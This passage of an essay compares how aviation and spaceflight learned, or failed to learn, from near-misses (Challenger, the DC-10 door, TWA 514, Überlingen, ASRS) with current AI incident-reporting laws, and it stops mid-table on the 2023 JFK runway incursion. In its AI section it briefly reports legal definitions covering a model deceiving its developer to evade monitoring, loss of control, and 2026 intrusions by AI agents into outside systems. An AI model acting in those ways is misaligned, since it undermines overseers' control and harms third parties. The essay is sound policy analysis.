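Challenger was due to launch on the morning of January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night. Thiokol's engineers had warned the evening before that the cold could stop the rings from sealing, but company executives and NASA managers rejected a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters. A joint failed and all seven people on board died.

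Before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of only those earlier flights that had damaged O-rings. They saw no clear pattern, since damage had occurred on both cool and warm days. The link to cold became clear when the commission added the undamaged flights to its charts. Nearly all of the warm launches had no damage, while every launch with a joint colder than 65°F had damaged rings.

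Investigators disagreed about why NASA kept flying. The commission blamed managers who knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and who failed to tell senior officials. To test whether this was misconduct, Vaughan studied in depth the three most controversial apparent rule violations, according to a passage of hers reproduced in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. She concluded that the managers had been following NASA's rules, which allowed waivers. The disagreement affects which reforms would work. A government can punish managers who hide a known danger and open a route for staff to report over their heads, but stricter obedience would have changed nothing if everyone followed the procedure while the standard itself drifted.

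Madsen and colleagues see the same process behind an airline accident in March 2000. Pilots landing at Burbank, California, had grown used to a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which had always worked even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Southwest Flight 1455 came in this way, ran off the end of the runway, broke through a metal blast fence and stopped near a petrol station, but nobody died. Other writers have since applied the idea to AI companies.

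### When repeated success is evidence of safety

It is sometimes reasonable to trust a record of success, as when people trust a bridge more after it has stood for 50 years. Participants in the evacuation experiment already knew the odds, so an earlier escape gave them no new information about the next storm. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows the true odds, and every trial without a failure is some evidence that they are good. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials and on exactly what happened in them.

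The shuttle's record can serve as an example. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Suppose that an outsider began by thinking the two figures equally likely to be right. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a record is

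0.99^24 ≈ 0.79 if the engineers are right

0.99999^24 ≈ 1.00 if the managers are right

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the engineers are right becomes

(0.5 × 0.79) ÷ (0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 1.00) ≈ 0.44

So 24 successful flights should have lowered the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 44%. Lowering it to 5% would have taken about 293 consecutive successful flights. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster.

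That calculation treats all 24 flights as alike, but a flight that comes back with eroded O-rings is different from one that comes back undamaged. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the joint has a serious flaw, and that a flawed joint erodes far more often than a sound one. With invented figures, a single flight changes the estimate as follows:

| Result of the flight | Chance if the joint is sound | Chance if it is flawed | Probability of a flaw afterwards |
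|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 98% | 79% | 8% |
| Erosion, but the joint holds | 2% | 20% | 53% |
| The joint fails | 0% | 1% | 100% |

An undamaged flight is mildly reassuring. A flight with erosion should raise the estimate from 10% to 53%, and it would take about 11 undamaged flights to cancel that increase. Someone who notes only that the shuttle came back would combine the first two rows and lower the estimate from 10% to 9.9%. That person would treat a near-miss as an ordinary success, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did.

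NASA's managers could accept that the joint did not work as designed and still argue that erosion was harmless. Past survivals were some evidence for that claim. If one case of erosion in five led to disaster, the chance of surviving ten cases would be only 11% (0.8^10), so ten survivals would make a rate that high unlikely. But at a rate of one in 50, which is still far too high for a crew, the chance of surviving all ten would be 82% (0.98^10), so the record would be only weak evidence against it.

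The argument also assumes that the next case will resemble the earlier ones. But the damage had spread to the secondary ring, and no earlier launch had been as cold as Challenger's. The earlier flights would have been fairly good evidence that the erosion was under control if it had reached the same depth every time, for reasons that engineers had worked out and tested. Feynman objected in particular to the claim of a "safety factor of three", which was based on gas having eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

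The same caution applies when the danger comes from how often people take a risk. Helicopters and airliners had passed close to each other near Washington for years before a helicopter and an airliner collided in January 2025. A long run of such encounters is evidence of frequent exposure as well as successful avoidance. Setting a limit before the first close call gives some protection against gradually accepting the risk, but only if the people under pressure to keep operating cannot waive it. Mulloy could waive the constraint on shuttle launches, so it never stopped a launch.

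## Aviation warnings that produced no binding order before people died

NASA's managers kept launching shuttles because they had come to see damaged O-rings as normal. By contrast, the people who dealt with three near-misses in civil aviation between 1972 and 2001 recognised a dangerous fault and warned others about it. Even so, no authority imposed a binding remedy until a similar failure had killed people.

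### The DC-10's cargo door

American Airlines Flight 96, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 flying from Los Angeles to New York, stopped at Detroit on June 12, 1972. Before departure, a ramp worker shut the rear cargo door. An electric motor drove the latches, and he then had to close a handle that slid a pin behind each latch to hold it in place. The handle would not close, so he forced it with his knee. This left a small vent door linked to the handle slightly crooked. He pointed this out to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure.

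The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. According to the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973), the failure then went through five stages:

1. The latch motor had too little voltage and stopped before the latches were fully closed. Fully closed latches would have held against the pressure inside the aircraft. These passed the load back through the motor's linkage to two bolts.
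2. The force on the handle bent the locking mechanism. The handle went flat without the pins in place, and the bent part probably pressed the switch that turned off the warning light in the cockpit. Tests showed that a force of about 120 pounds was enough.
3. As the aircraft climbed, the air outside grew thinner and the load on the door increased. The manufacturer estimated that a pressure difference of 4.5 pounds per square inch would break the bolts. They broke at about 11,750 feet, over Windsor, Ontario, and the door blew off.
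4. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, but the cabin above stayed pressurised because this hold had no vents to the cabin. At 4.5 pounds per square inch, the cabin floor had to bear about 650 pounds on every square foot. Part of it collapsed.
5. The control cables to the tail ran through the floor beams. The collapse cut some of them and jammed others.

The captain thought another aircraft had hit his. He had no rudder, very heavy elevator controls and no control over the engine in the tail, but he landed at Detroit 19 minutes later. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries. The flight was both a non-fatal accident and a near-miss, because luck had limited the damage. The floor collapsed in a section of a lounge that had no seats and, at that moment, no passengers.

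Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew that a cargo door had blown off during tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. By the spring of 1972, three airlines had reported latch motors that failed to work the doors. On May 30, two weeks before the accident, McDonnell Douglas responded with a service bulletin recommending thicker wiring. The bulletin treated the fault as a cause of flight delays, since workers had to latch the doors by hand. Service bulletins are advisory, and American Airlines had not yet acted on this one.

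On July 6 the NTSB sent the FAA its *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972). The board asked for a lock that made it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were in place. It also asked for vents between the cabin and the rear hold, because it believed a sudden loss of pressure in the hold should not endanger the flight, whatever the cause. The vents would have reduced the load on the floor even if the new lock failed.

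FAA administrator John Shaffer replied the next day in a letter reprinted in the NTSB report. He wrote that airlines were checking the doors and would make the changes in two service bulletins within 300 hours. He added that complete venting might not be feasible, but that the FAA would consider the recommendations. He did not mention a compulsory order.

According to the FAA's own account of the case, its staff drafted an emergency airworthiness directive, which would have been legally binding. McDonnell Douglas proposed modifying the DC-10 through service bulletins instead, and the agency agreed. Time called this a "gentleman's agreement". *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, uses the same term and attributes the agreement to the FAA's double duty to keep aviation safe and to promote the industry. A directive is public, and bad publicity for the DC-10 would have helped Lockheed, which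 made a rival aircraft. This is a plausible motive for avoiding a directive, but Shaffer's letter does not confirm it.

About two weeks after the accident, Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, a subcontractor for the cargo doors, wrote a memorandum to his superior, J. B. Hurt. He warned that the door's basic safety had become progressively worse, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. He expected doors to come open again during the DC-10's twenty or more years of service, and he worried that Convair would be liable for a crash. His warning was accurate, but neither he nor Hurt could order airlines to change the door.

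On March 3, 1974, Turkish Airlines Flight 981 left Paris for London with 346 people on board, most of them passengers who had booked it because of a strike at British Airways. About ten minutes after take-off, the rear cargo door blew off at roughly 11,000 feet. According to France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the cabin floor was heavily loaded with passengers, whereas the floor at Windsor had been lightly loaded. The floor collapsed, throwing out six passengers in their seats and cutting the cables that controlled the aircraft's pitch. The DC-10 crashed into a forest 77 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

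The two doors failed in almost the same way. The shaft that drove the latches had stopped 18.7 millimetres short of full extension at Windsor and 19.5 millimetres short on the Turkish aircraft. After Windsor, McDonnell Douglas designed a plate to prevent anyone from forcing the handle. The company's records showed that the Turkish aircraft had the plate, but investigators found that nobody had installed it. The locking pins and the switch for the warning light were also out of adjustment.

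French investigators concluded that the Windsor accident had made these risks clear and that no effective correction had followed. They recommended that regulators use airworthiness directives whenever safety was at serious risk, whatever the financial cost. In its account, the FAA is more doubtful that a directive would have prevented this crash. The airline's records already showed the work as complete, so an order to do the same work might have changed nothing.

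That objection applies to an order about the door, but the NTSB had also asked for vents, which would have relieved pressure on the floor regardless of what the door records showed. Partial venting might not have saved the aircraft, but the board had recommended it because a door might fail again. The agreement with McDonnell Douglas did not include the vents.

The FAA acted quickly after the crash. On March 7 it ordered all DC-10 operators to make the door modifications in the existing service bulletins, and on March 22 it also required a redesigned locking system. In 1975 it required stronger protection against floor collapse on all wide-body airliners then in service, including those made by Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus. It later changed its design standards to prevent aircraft with an unlocked door from building up unsafe pressure and to let crews inspect the locks directly.

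After the Paris crash, the FAA did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989. In 1987 a door opened on a Pan Am Boeing 747, but no one died. In February 1989 a door opened on United Airlines Flight 811, a 747 that had left Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost at sea. The NTSB named the slow response of Boeing and the FAA to the Pan Am incident as a contributing cause.

### The approach to Dulles

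On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller told the crew they were "cleared" for the approach. They began descending to 1,800 feet, although that minimum applied only after a point called Round Hill, closer to the airport. Code7700's *Case Study TWA 514* lists minimum altitudes of 3,000 to 3,700 feet for the routes west of Round Hill. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain 25 nautical miles northwest of Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

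The crew had misunderstood the clearance. Pilots could take it to mean that they were free to descend and that the controller was keeping them clear of high ground, while controllers could assume that pilots would keep to the minimum altitudes on their charts. The NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) gives the crew's decision to descend too early as the probable cause, but also cites unclear air traffic control procedures.

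About six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake. According to an NTSB passage reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, the flight was cleared for the same approach and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching Round Hill. The crew survived, and United learned of the event through a new programme that let staff report safety problems anonymously. The airline then sent its pilots a notice to prevent another such descent.

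Somebody reported the error, and United recognised the danger and responded within weeks, although these steps usually fail. But the programme was internal, and United could instruct only its own crews. Airlines had no national system for sharing confidential reports with competitors, so TWA's pilots flew the same approach without the warning. United also could not change the instructions that controllers used, so its own pilots still had to compensate for the ambiguity.

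Anonymity encouraged the crew to come forward, but it probably also made this harder to fix, because an airline that promises to protect its staff has a reason to keep the details to itself. An airline may also be reluctant to tell competitors or a regulator that one of its aircraft nearly hit a mountain. The NTSB praised the programme for catching the error, but the benefit did not extend beyond the company.

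The board noted that various organisations had seen a problem with the phrase "cleared for the approach" for several years. United's report of the near-miss added a specific place and a specific misunderstanding to this general concern. The FAA would have had little time to write a new rule in the six weeks between the two flights, but it could have warned every airline about Dulles.

The Flight Safety Foundation credits the December 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 with prompting calls for terrain warning systems, confidential reporting and clearer communication between pilots and controllers. The National Transportation Safety Board also recommended that the FAA require controllers to issue safety advisories, according to the FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974*. After the crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when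 they are too close to the ground, and the United States set up a national confidential reporting system in 1976. Under current US rules, a pilot cleared for an approach while off a published route must keep the last assigned altitude until the aircraft reaches one.

### Opposite instructions over Japan and Germany

On January 31, 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft were on crossing courses at about 37,000 feet. Flight 907, a Boeing 747, had just left Tokyo, and Flight 958, a DC-10, was arriving from South Korea. A trainee controller noticed the conflict but mistakenly told the 747, instead of the DC-10, to descend, according to the Aviation Safety Network. Immediately afterwards, the 747's collision-warning device signaled its crew to climb, and the DC-10's signaled its crew to descend.

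These devices exchange signals to coordinate their instructions, so if one aircraft is to climb, the other is to descend. The system works only if both crews follow it. A controller at that time could not see the instructions on his screen and might contradict them without knowing it. The 747's captain kept descending as the controller had instructed, and the DC-10's crew followed their device, so both aircraft descended.

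The aircraft avoided each other at the last moment. More than 670 people were on board, so a collision could have been the deadliest accident in aviation history. An early report by Jeziorski put the gap at about 10 metres and counted 30 injuries, with nine people in hospital. Japanese investigators later estimated that the aircraft had been 20 to 60 metres apart vertically and 105 to 165 metres apart horizontally.

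At the time, countries did not agree on what a pilot should do in this situation. Under US rules, pilots were to follow the device, but ICAO's international rules did not address the point, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012). German investigators later described the ICAO rules as ambiguous and found that regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Flights between other countries therefore could not rely on the US rule.

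The same conflict arose over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of July 1, 2002. A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots were approaching each other at the same altitude. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, then their collision-avoidance device signaled them to climb. They followed the controller. The 757's crew also descended, as their own device signaled. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

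The uncertain rule was one cause of the collision, but the investigators also criticised the Swiss company that controlled the airspace for failings in training and safety management. A better-run control centre might have separated the aircraft before either device sounded. But once the devices had given instructions, a clear rule that both crews followed would probably have prevented the collision.

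It is harder to say whether ICAO ignored a warning from Japan, because sources disagree on the timing. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* places Japan's appeal to ICAO before the German collision. FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, however, dates the official recommendation to a July 2002 report by Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission. That report came out on July 12, 11 days after the collision. Fullbrook (2002) also describes the investigators' request as coming after the collision. Japan may have raised the matter with ICAO earlier, but its formal recommendation came too late to prevent the crash, so at least some of the delay was in Japan's own investigation.

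Germany made a similar recommendation three months after Japan's report, and ICAO amended its rules in November 2003 to give the device priority. The amendment came about 16 months after the collision, even though 71 people had died and both governments had asked for the change. If Japan had made its recommendation on the day of the near-miss and ICAO had taken 16 months to act, the new rule would have appeared around the end of May 2002, leaving airlines only a month to train their crews before the collision. A quicker Japanese investigation might therefore not have prevented the collision without an interim warning.

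Written rules also need repeating. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the safety newsletter ACAS II Bulletin, was still using the Japanese case to remind pilots to follow their collision avoidance system.

### Where each warning stopped

| | DC-10 cargo door | Approach to Dulles | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from near-miss to crash | 21 months | About 6 weeks | 17 months |
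| Who could require a remedy | FAA | FAA | ICAO and national regulators |
| Where the warning stopped | At the FAA, which chose voluntary action | Inside United Airlines | During the investigation, and between differing national rules |
| What was missing | A binding order | A way to warn other airlines | A prompt international decision |

In each pair, the near-miss and the crash had much the same cause, but the consequences depended partly on details that had little to do with the original fault. An empty lounge helped save the aircraft over Windsor, and the Japanese crews could see each other in daylight.

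The DC-10 case is the clearest example of the FAA failing to use authority it already had. The agency had 21 months, a detailed diagnosis and a draft directive. The order it issued four days after the Paris crash relied on modifications that McDonnell Douglas had already designed, so technical difficulty cannot explain the delay. A confidential reporting system might have carried United's warning to TWA, but it would not have helped in the DC-10 case, where the FAA already had the information it needed.

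## How near-misses are reported, in aviation and in AI

The United States set up a national reporting system for aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), within 17 months of the TWA crash near Dulles. ASRS collects accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, removes their names and shares the lessons. It protects people who report near-misses, but the protection does not cover accidents. Most AI reporting laws, by contrast, generally require a report only after someone or something has been harmed.

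### Why the regulator gave its scheme to NASA

The FAA first ran a voluntary reporting programme itself, starting on April 30, 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so anyone who reported their own mistake was admitting it to the agency that could punish them. On August 15 the FAA signed an agreement to hand the work to NASA, which does aviation research but does not regulate airlines. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular on the current rules, NASA could ensure anonymity, which would bring in more information.

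NASA began taking reports on April 15, 1976, with funding from the FAA. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the founding principles as voluntary reporting, confidentiality, freedom from punishment and independence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) points out another advantage of independence. A regulator may prefer not to ask for reports that could make it look bad, while an agency with no regulatory record to defend has less reason to avoid them.

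### From a confession to an alert

A report goes through six stages:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form, on paper or online. A separate strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Staff check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA forwards those reports with the name still attached. Crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.
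3. If anything in the remaining reports is unclear, analysts can use the strip to contact the reporter.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. Analysts delete everything else that could identify the reporter or anyone named in the account.
6. If the report points to a hazard that needs correcting, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with authority over it. Other reports go into a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter.

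This procedure largely avoids the trade-off that Gnoni and Saleh described between named and anonymous reports. NASA keeps the reporter's name on an ASRS report only long enough to ask the reporter questions. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it.

### What the immunity covers

Reporters have two protections. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. That rule alone would leave a pilot exposed if the FAA learned of the mistake from somewhere else, such as a controller's records. For such cases the FAA waives the penalty, on the reasoning that filing a report shows a constructive attitude. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

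- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude by mistake, lands safely and files a report three days later. A month later, the FAA opens a case based on the controller's account. The pilot shows the stamped strip from her report, and the FAA records a violation but does not suspend her licence. If she makes another such mistake two years later, the recorded violation disqualifies her from a second waiver. She can still report the mistake, and the FAA cannot use the report against her.

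The penalty waiver most benefits a pilot who suspects that someone else noticed the mistake. If nobody did, the pilot is unlikely to be penalized and has little to gain from the waiver. Reports of unnoticed mistakes therefore depend more on the pilot's concern for safety, or on trust that filing a report will do no harm.

In the late 1970s the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed changing what he called "blanket immunity", because the agency believed the immunity kept it from enforcing its rules properly. He modified the proposal after the aviation community objected. The present conditions are a compromise between learning about mistakes and punishing them, and they leave accidents subject to punishment and formal investigation.

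### What the reports can show

Since 1976, NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. It generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of that month's reports, and controllers and mechanics filed about 3% each. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, roughly one for every 250 reports, including 13 about airports and 8 about air traffic control.

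These numbers do not measure how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report. Suppose crews take a wrong turn at an airport 200 times in one year and report a quarter of the cases, making 50 reports. The next year the airport repaints its signs and publicises the problem. Wrong turns fall to 120, but crews now report half of them, making 60 reports. Reports have risen by 20% even though mistakes have fallen by 40%. Differences between professions are just as hard to interpret. Controllers have a separate reporting programme with its own terms, so their small share of ASRS reports does not show that they make few errors.

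The reports also don't record how many flights or manoeuvres could have produced the same mistake. Madsen and colleagues could calculate a rate of near-collisions for Memphis because surveillance equipment had recorded the aircraft that passed each other safely as well as those that nearly collided. Voluntary reports cover only the failures. NASA also doesn't check whether a report is accurate, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The agency passes information to authorities that can investigate and decide whether to act.

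NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. The airport, manufacturer or regulator that receives it decides what to do. The system therefore helps with two of the steps between a near-miss and a rule, recording the event and reporting it to someone with the power to act, but it does little about the later steps.

Some reports have contributed to binding rules. NASA credits the system with considerable input to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. NASA also credits it with a part in the origins of collision-warning devices. Both claims come from NASA's own anniversary newsletter, which does not separate the effect of the reports from that of crashes in the same years. NASA concedes in the newsletter that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

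### Whether AI laws cover events without harm

Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that, as of November 2025, required incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since completed its own law. The table compares the main American and European rules with a widely used international definition.

| Text | Legal status | Does it require a report when nobody has come to harm? |
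|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if a model deceives its developer in a dangerous way |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | Adopted; duties for high-risk systems postponed | No, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that sign it | Implements the Act's reporting regime |
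| OECD definition of an AI incident | No legal force | Treats possible harm as a separate category, "hazard" |

California's law applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law's four-part definition of a "critical safety incident". The first three parts cover unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results; harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage; and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

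Only the fourth part applies before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

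This definition leaves out many events that an engineer would call near-misses. If thieves copy a model's weights and investigators recover them before anyone misuses them, the developer need not report the theft, because nobody has died. The 2026 intrusions, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, injured nobody, so the definition would cover them only through its clause on deception.

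New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, so it also covers events without harm only in narrow cases. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Its "serious incident" is a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

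- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must notify national regulators within two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure, within 10 days if someone dies, and within 15 days for other serious incidents. This would cover a death caused by a faulty medical system, but not a near-miss. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

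Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models agree to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report incidents. The code names four areas of high risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules as of April 2026 and concluded that no binding AI framework required near-miss reporting. They treat California's clause on deception as a trigger that does not depend on confirmed harm, which is much narrower than a general duty to report near-misses.

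Like the EU, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, separates incidents from potential harm. It defines an AI incident as an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption, a violation of rights or damage, and classes potential harm as a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, instead includes any "alleged harm or near harm event". The same close call can therefore be an incident in one collection and absent from another, which makes their totals hard to compare. Even within one collection it is unclear what to count, because AI has no unit as convenient as the flight in aviation. Sidhu and colleagues ask, for example, whether a fault that recurs in many copies of a model is one incident or many.

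### Testing the thresholds

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, then tested them on ten cases. A series of questions, starting with whether AI was a cause, sorts each case into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Five cases came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

One of the alerts was a near-miss in which security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software. Little harm followed, but an attacker could have done a great deal. The case reached the alert level only because the framework includes a question about near-misses, and a rule that required serious harm would have excluded it.

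In another close call, Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, but the framework discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI had helped. That may be the right decision, but it depends on what the suspects asked a chatbot, which the chatbot's owner is best placed to know.

This uneven access to information is also the main argument against waiting for harm before requiring a report. A developer may discover that its model helped someone with a weapon, or that the model's weights were stolen, but never learn what happened next. The people who see the eventual harm may not know that a model was involved. A rule triggered by harm would therefore require the developer to judge something it cannot observe. Gomez and colleagues propose instead that help with such weapons, theft of weights and loss of control should automatically trigger a report. They borrow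 the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

The researchers chose the ten cases, designed the criteria and made the judgments themselves, which is an obvious weakness of the exercise. It shows that a near-miss question can catch something that harm thresholds miss, but it cannot show how often this would happen or how many useless reports the question would bring in.

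The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, rated 24 countries on their readiness for frontier AI. Using public evidence up to the end of August, it found "relatively stable arrangements" for incident reporting and near-miss sharing in six of them. But near-miss coverage is only one of six yes-or-no items behind that rating. The second-highest tier requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling a real incident. The highest tier also requires a formal way to share information, plus either near-miss coverage or a record of official responses to incidents in public databases. A country can therefore reach the highest tier without asking anyone to report near-misses, so the figure of six does not show how many countries ask for such reports.

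### Whether aviation's model would work for AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems from nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reporting generally applied to serious harm, while near-miss systems tended to be voluntary. They found few systems that both helped the industry learn and held companies to account, because learning depends on candid reports, which the threat of fines discourages. An industry may need a separate system for each purpose, as aviation has.

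By that standard, the American and European AI laws supply mainly the mandatory half. Mandatory reporting can work. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states, however, exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap saw about 13% fewer complaints related to breaches. A definition that requires proof of injury could give AI developers a similar reason not to report a theft when its consequences are unknown.

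The main argument for adding voluntary reporting is that it would capture many more incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law limited to serious harm leaves out most of the available evidence. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that fewer near-misses mean fewer accidents. Woodier's review found much less support for that in healthcare, so we can expect more reports to provide more information, but not yet to improve safety.

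ASRS is hard to copy. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, again as a neutral party, but by 2022 only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective, so a trusted agency is evidently not enough if employers see no benefit in taking part.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A general-purpose model can do harm in a bank, a school or a hospital, so knowledge of its failures is spread among many more people than work around aircraft.

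When knowledge is spread across many organizations, reporting can be too. In the United States, 22 federal agencies oversee at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The armed forces face a related problem with near-misses. For a study commissioned by the Pentagon, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) consulted specialists in six separate military systems, covering matters as different as bird strikes, parachute drops and naval cranes.

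Reports from individuals are still worth having. Software monitors AI services continuously, but Sidhu and colleagues describe a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Staff at AI companies are likely to notice things that no monitor was set up to catch, as pilots do.

AI engineers would need a different kind of protection than pilots do. The FAA's promise to waive penalties is valuable to pilots because the agency controls their licences. An AI engineer has no federal licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, which a regulator's promise would not prevent. Doctors have some of the same worries. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings.

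## US runway close calls of 2023 and the Potomac collision of 2025

Aviation records its close calls unusually well, but recording them does not always lead to a fix. In response to a series of near-collisions on American runways in early 2023, the FAA held a safety summit, commissioned an outside review and started work on new warning tools, all within the year. During the same period, helicopters and airliners often passed close to each other beside Reagan National Airport in Washington. The FAA did not move the helicopter route until after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there on January 29, 2025, killing 67 people.

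A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the area protected for take-offs and landings. The FAA grades incursions by severity:

- **A:** the aircraft narrowly avoid a collision.
- **B:** there is a significant potential for a collision, and someone may have to react quickly to prevent it.
- **C:** there is ample time or distance to avoid a collision.
- **D:** there is no immediate effect on safety, as when a lone vehicle strays onto an empty runway.

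### The wrong runway at JFK

On the evening of January 13, 2023, an American Airlines Boeing 777 bound for London was taxiing at New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK). A controller had told the crew to turn right onto a taxiway that crossed runway 31L and led to the start of runway 4L, where they would take off. The captain missed the turn, took the next one and crossed runway 4L, where a Delta Boeing 737 had just begun its take-off. The two aircraft carried 308 people.

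The 777's three pilots were all busy, according to the NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024). The final figures for the aircraft's load, which crews normally receive just after leaving the gate, had arrived late. The first officer took the tablet showing the airport map off its mount to check the take-off calculations with the captain, while the third pilot cleared away paperwork. As they reached the runway, the captain said that they were cleared to cross, but their clearance was only for 31L, a different runway. The ground controller had seen the 777 turn left and thought it was starting a wide right turn.

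JFK had two automatic warning systems. The first was a set of red lights in the taxiway that come on when an aircraft taking off reaches a certain speed. That evening they came on just as the 777's nose crossed the holding line, too late for the crew to stop short of it. The second, an alarm in the control tower, sounded two seconds later, and the controller cancelled Delta's take-off within another five seconds.

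| Time (p.m.) | American 777 | Delta 737 |
|---|---|---|
| 8:44:40 | Crosses the holding line at 11 knots | 3,900 feet from the crossing point, at 47 knots |
| 8:44:50 | Nose enters the runway | 2,700 feet away, at 94 knots |
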